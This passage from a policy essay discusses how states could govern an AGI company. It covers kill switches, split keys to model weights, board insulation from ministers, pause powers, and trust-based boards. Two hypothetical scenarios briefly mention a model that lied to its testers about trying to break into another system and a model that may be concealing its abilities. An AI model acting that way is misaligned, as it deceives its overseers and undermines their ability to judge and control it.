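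The owner therefore needs ways to stop the company without relying on its managers. Forethought's plan for an international project would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, it would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of those countries. A single state could adapt the idea by dividing the keys between the government, the legislature and a court, so that none of them could take the models alone. But if one of them lost its key or refused to co-operate, the others might be unable to use a model they urgently needed, so the law would have to set the number of keys required.

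### A minister orders deployment

In one hypothetical case, a state owns an AGI company outright. Its board has seven directors, two of whose terms end each year, and releasing a new model requires five votes. Safety staff report that the latest model lied to its testers about an attempt to break into another computer system. Five directors vote against release. The minister who holds the state's shares believes a rival country is about to deploy a similar model, and orders the company to supply this one to the armed forces within a week.

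Under the guidelines, releasing a product is the company's decision. If safety findings are not on the state's published list of subjects on which it can give instructions, the directors can refuse an order about them. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could later ask to see the record of the exchange.

The minister could openly change the company's objectives to put military supply first. This would put pressure on the board, but it would still have to decide whether this model was safe enough to supply.

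Replacing the directors would be slow. They should lose their seats only for good cause, and an unwelcome safety finding is not good cause. The minister has two votes and needs five to release the model. Even if every seat that comes up belongs to an opponent, the minister will have four votes after one year and will not have enough until the second. If release required only a simple majority, the minister would have enough votes after one year. Either way, the delay gives engineers time to fix the model and legislators time to ask what is wrong with it.

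Insulating the board from ministers helps only if the law supports it. A government that could dismiss directors at will, as Brazil's presidents in effect could with the heads of Petrobras, might replace the whole board within days. A Canadian-style directive would be even simpler for the government, because the directors could comply without being accountable for the consequences. The state would have to bar ministers from issuing directives on safety findings and protect directors from dismissal over them.

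As with Intel, a government can also pressure a company without using shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the US Department of War's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 over the military use of AI. Rules about shareholders cannot protect a board from a government that threatens to cancel contracts or pass a law.

The board may be wrong. If the rival really is about to attack and the model could help defend hospitals and power stations, two years is far too long to wait. The minister should be able to ask a second group of experts to review the safety case within days. That group, but not the minister, could overrule the board on the evidence.

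### A board resists a pause

A year later, the same company is training a larger model. Intelligence officers tell the government that the model may be concealing its abilities, and the government orders a 30-day pause. The directors find the evidence weak. Each day of delay costs the company €50 million and a foreign competitor is only six weeks behind, so they vote six to one to continue training.

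The rules that stopped the minister from interfering also protect a board that refuses to pause training. The government cannot order a pause because the training schedule is an operational matter, a pause is not on the published list of instructions, and the company's mission has not changed. It can argue that the refusal is good cause for dismissing the directors, but they can contest this in court while the training continues. This can happen even if the directors are honest and well qualified and none of them is a minister's friend.

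The directors' duty to the company makes the problem worse. If a catastrophe would cost society €10 trillion, the pause, which would cost €1.5 billion, is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of one by more than 0.015 percentage points. The company can lose only its own value of €500 billion, so directors who consider the company alone would want a reduction of at least 0.3 points, 20 times as much. These sums leave out the danger that a less careful competitor takes the lead. That danger is a fair argument against pausing, but a government that can negotiate with the competitor's government is better placed than a board to judge it.

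The guidelines do leave the government another way to impose the pause. Under Guideline III.E, state-owned companies should obey the same laws as everyone else, so a safety regulator with power over all AI developers could order the pause, and the board would have to comply. But the regulator would need to have that power before the emergency and be able to use it within hours.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal deals with both scenarios by making the project easier to stop than to continue. The president could order an immediate halt to training. So could any member of the technical staff who suspected imminent danger, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Moving past a checkpoint would take a supermajority of the board. Insulation would then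 protect directors who refuse to release a model without protecting those who refuse to stop.

A government could abuse the power to pause the project. It could threaten a costly halt unless the company hired the president's allies, or stop everyone else's work while a loyal team kept using the best model. The law could reduce these dangers by making every pause apply to the government's own users, requiring a written explanation to the legislature, and ending each pause after 30 days unless a court or the legislature extended it. The law should also limit pauses to training and new releases, because switching off a model that hospitals already depend on could lead to deaths.

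### Four alternative designs

Governments have other ways of keeping politicians at a distance, and each can be tried on the two scenarios.

| Design | A minister orders deployment | A board resists a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Central-bank-style independence | The board can refuse, and its members keep their jobs | The government has to change the law or rely on a regulator |
| Appointments split between branches | The minister needs allies in another branch to change the board | The government needs the same allies |
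| Legislative confirmation of appointments and removals | The legislature can block the directors' dismissal | The legislature can approve it, if it is convinced and can meet quickly |
| A trust that elects directors | The minister has no vote on who sits on the board | The government has to persuade the trustees or rely on a regulator |

#### Central-bank-style independence

A central bank's leaders typically have long terms, a narrow goal such as 2 percent inflation, and legal protection from instructions. This independence is acceptable largely because anyone can judge their performance by the monthly inflation rate. AI safety has no such measure, and an AGI company might make its worst mistake only once. Its board would also have far more influence over weapons, jobs and scientific research than most voters would give to people they cannot remove. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the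 board to technical safety, but acknowledges that no clear line separates safety from strategy. For example, a director who fears that a rival will win may accept a weaker safety case without realizing it.

#### Appointments split between branches

Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes his June 2026 bill, under which seven commissioners would vote the public's shares in the largest AI companies. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so no single office could fill the commission alone. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

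The parties may divide a bipartisan list between them, and commissioners who owe their seats to a party may then vote as its delegates, which Guideline VI.A is meant to prevent. The commission's task is also very broad. It must block decisions that hurt Americans and push for ones that help them, which could include anything from a model's release date to the site of a data centre.

Split boards can also deadlock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders says the government would have "an equal representation on each company's board". If public and private directors disagree and neither side has a casting vote, a tie blocks any action that needs a majority, whether that is releasing a model or stopping a dangerous training run.

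#### Legislative confirmation

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Confirmation makes it harder to appoint someone plainly unqualified, but it doesn't protect a good director from removal. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Senate-confirmed member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Forethought suggests that the legislature could be required to approve both appointments to the top positions and removals from them.

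Even then, the protection depends on who controls the legislature. A president whose party has a majority may get loyal directors confirmed and others dismissed quickly. A hostile legislature may refuse to confirm anyone, so the board slowly empties. The law can at least ensure that vacancies make a release harder to approve. If a release needs four votes out of five seats, even when some are vacant, a board with only three members cannot release anything.

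#### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the best-known trust in the industry, an independent body of five trustees whose special shares let them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against those of its shareholders.

The trust's right to elect most directors did not guarantee its directors a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of those four was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, who could break ties.

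Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public changes the balance of control again. The company's filing of 26 October 2026 lets the trust elect a majority of the board, but gives the seven co-founders, through a single share, 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The founders lose this control once the number of them in their holding company has been below three for 90 days. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of shareholders, whom the trust is supposed to check, can amend it without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them.

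Trustees also choose their own successors in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when it announced a new trustee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest appointment in October. A group that selects its own members can stay independent of politicians for a long time, but its members can also come to share blind spots that voters have no way to correct.

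A state could give such a trust the right to elect the board of its AGI company, so that ministers would not directly control the directors. It would then have to decide who chooses the trustees. If ministers do, they could capture the trust just as they could a state-owned holding company. If the trustees choose each other, a public company with enormous power answers to five private citizens. The legislature could confirm new trustees and a court could remove those who broke their duties, but the trust would then be only as independent as the legislature.
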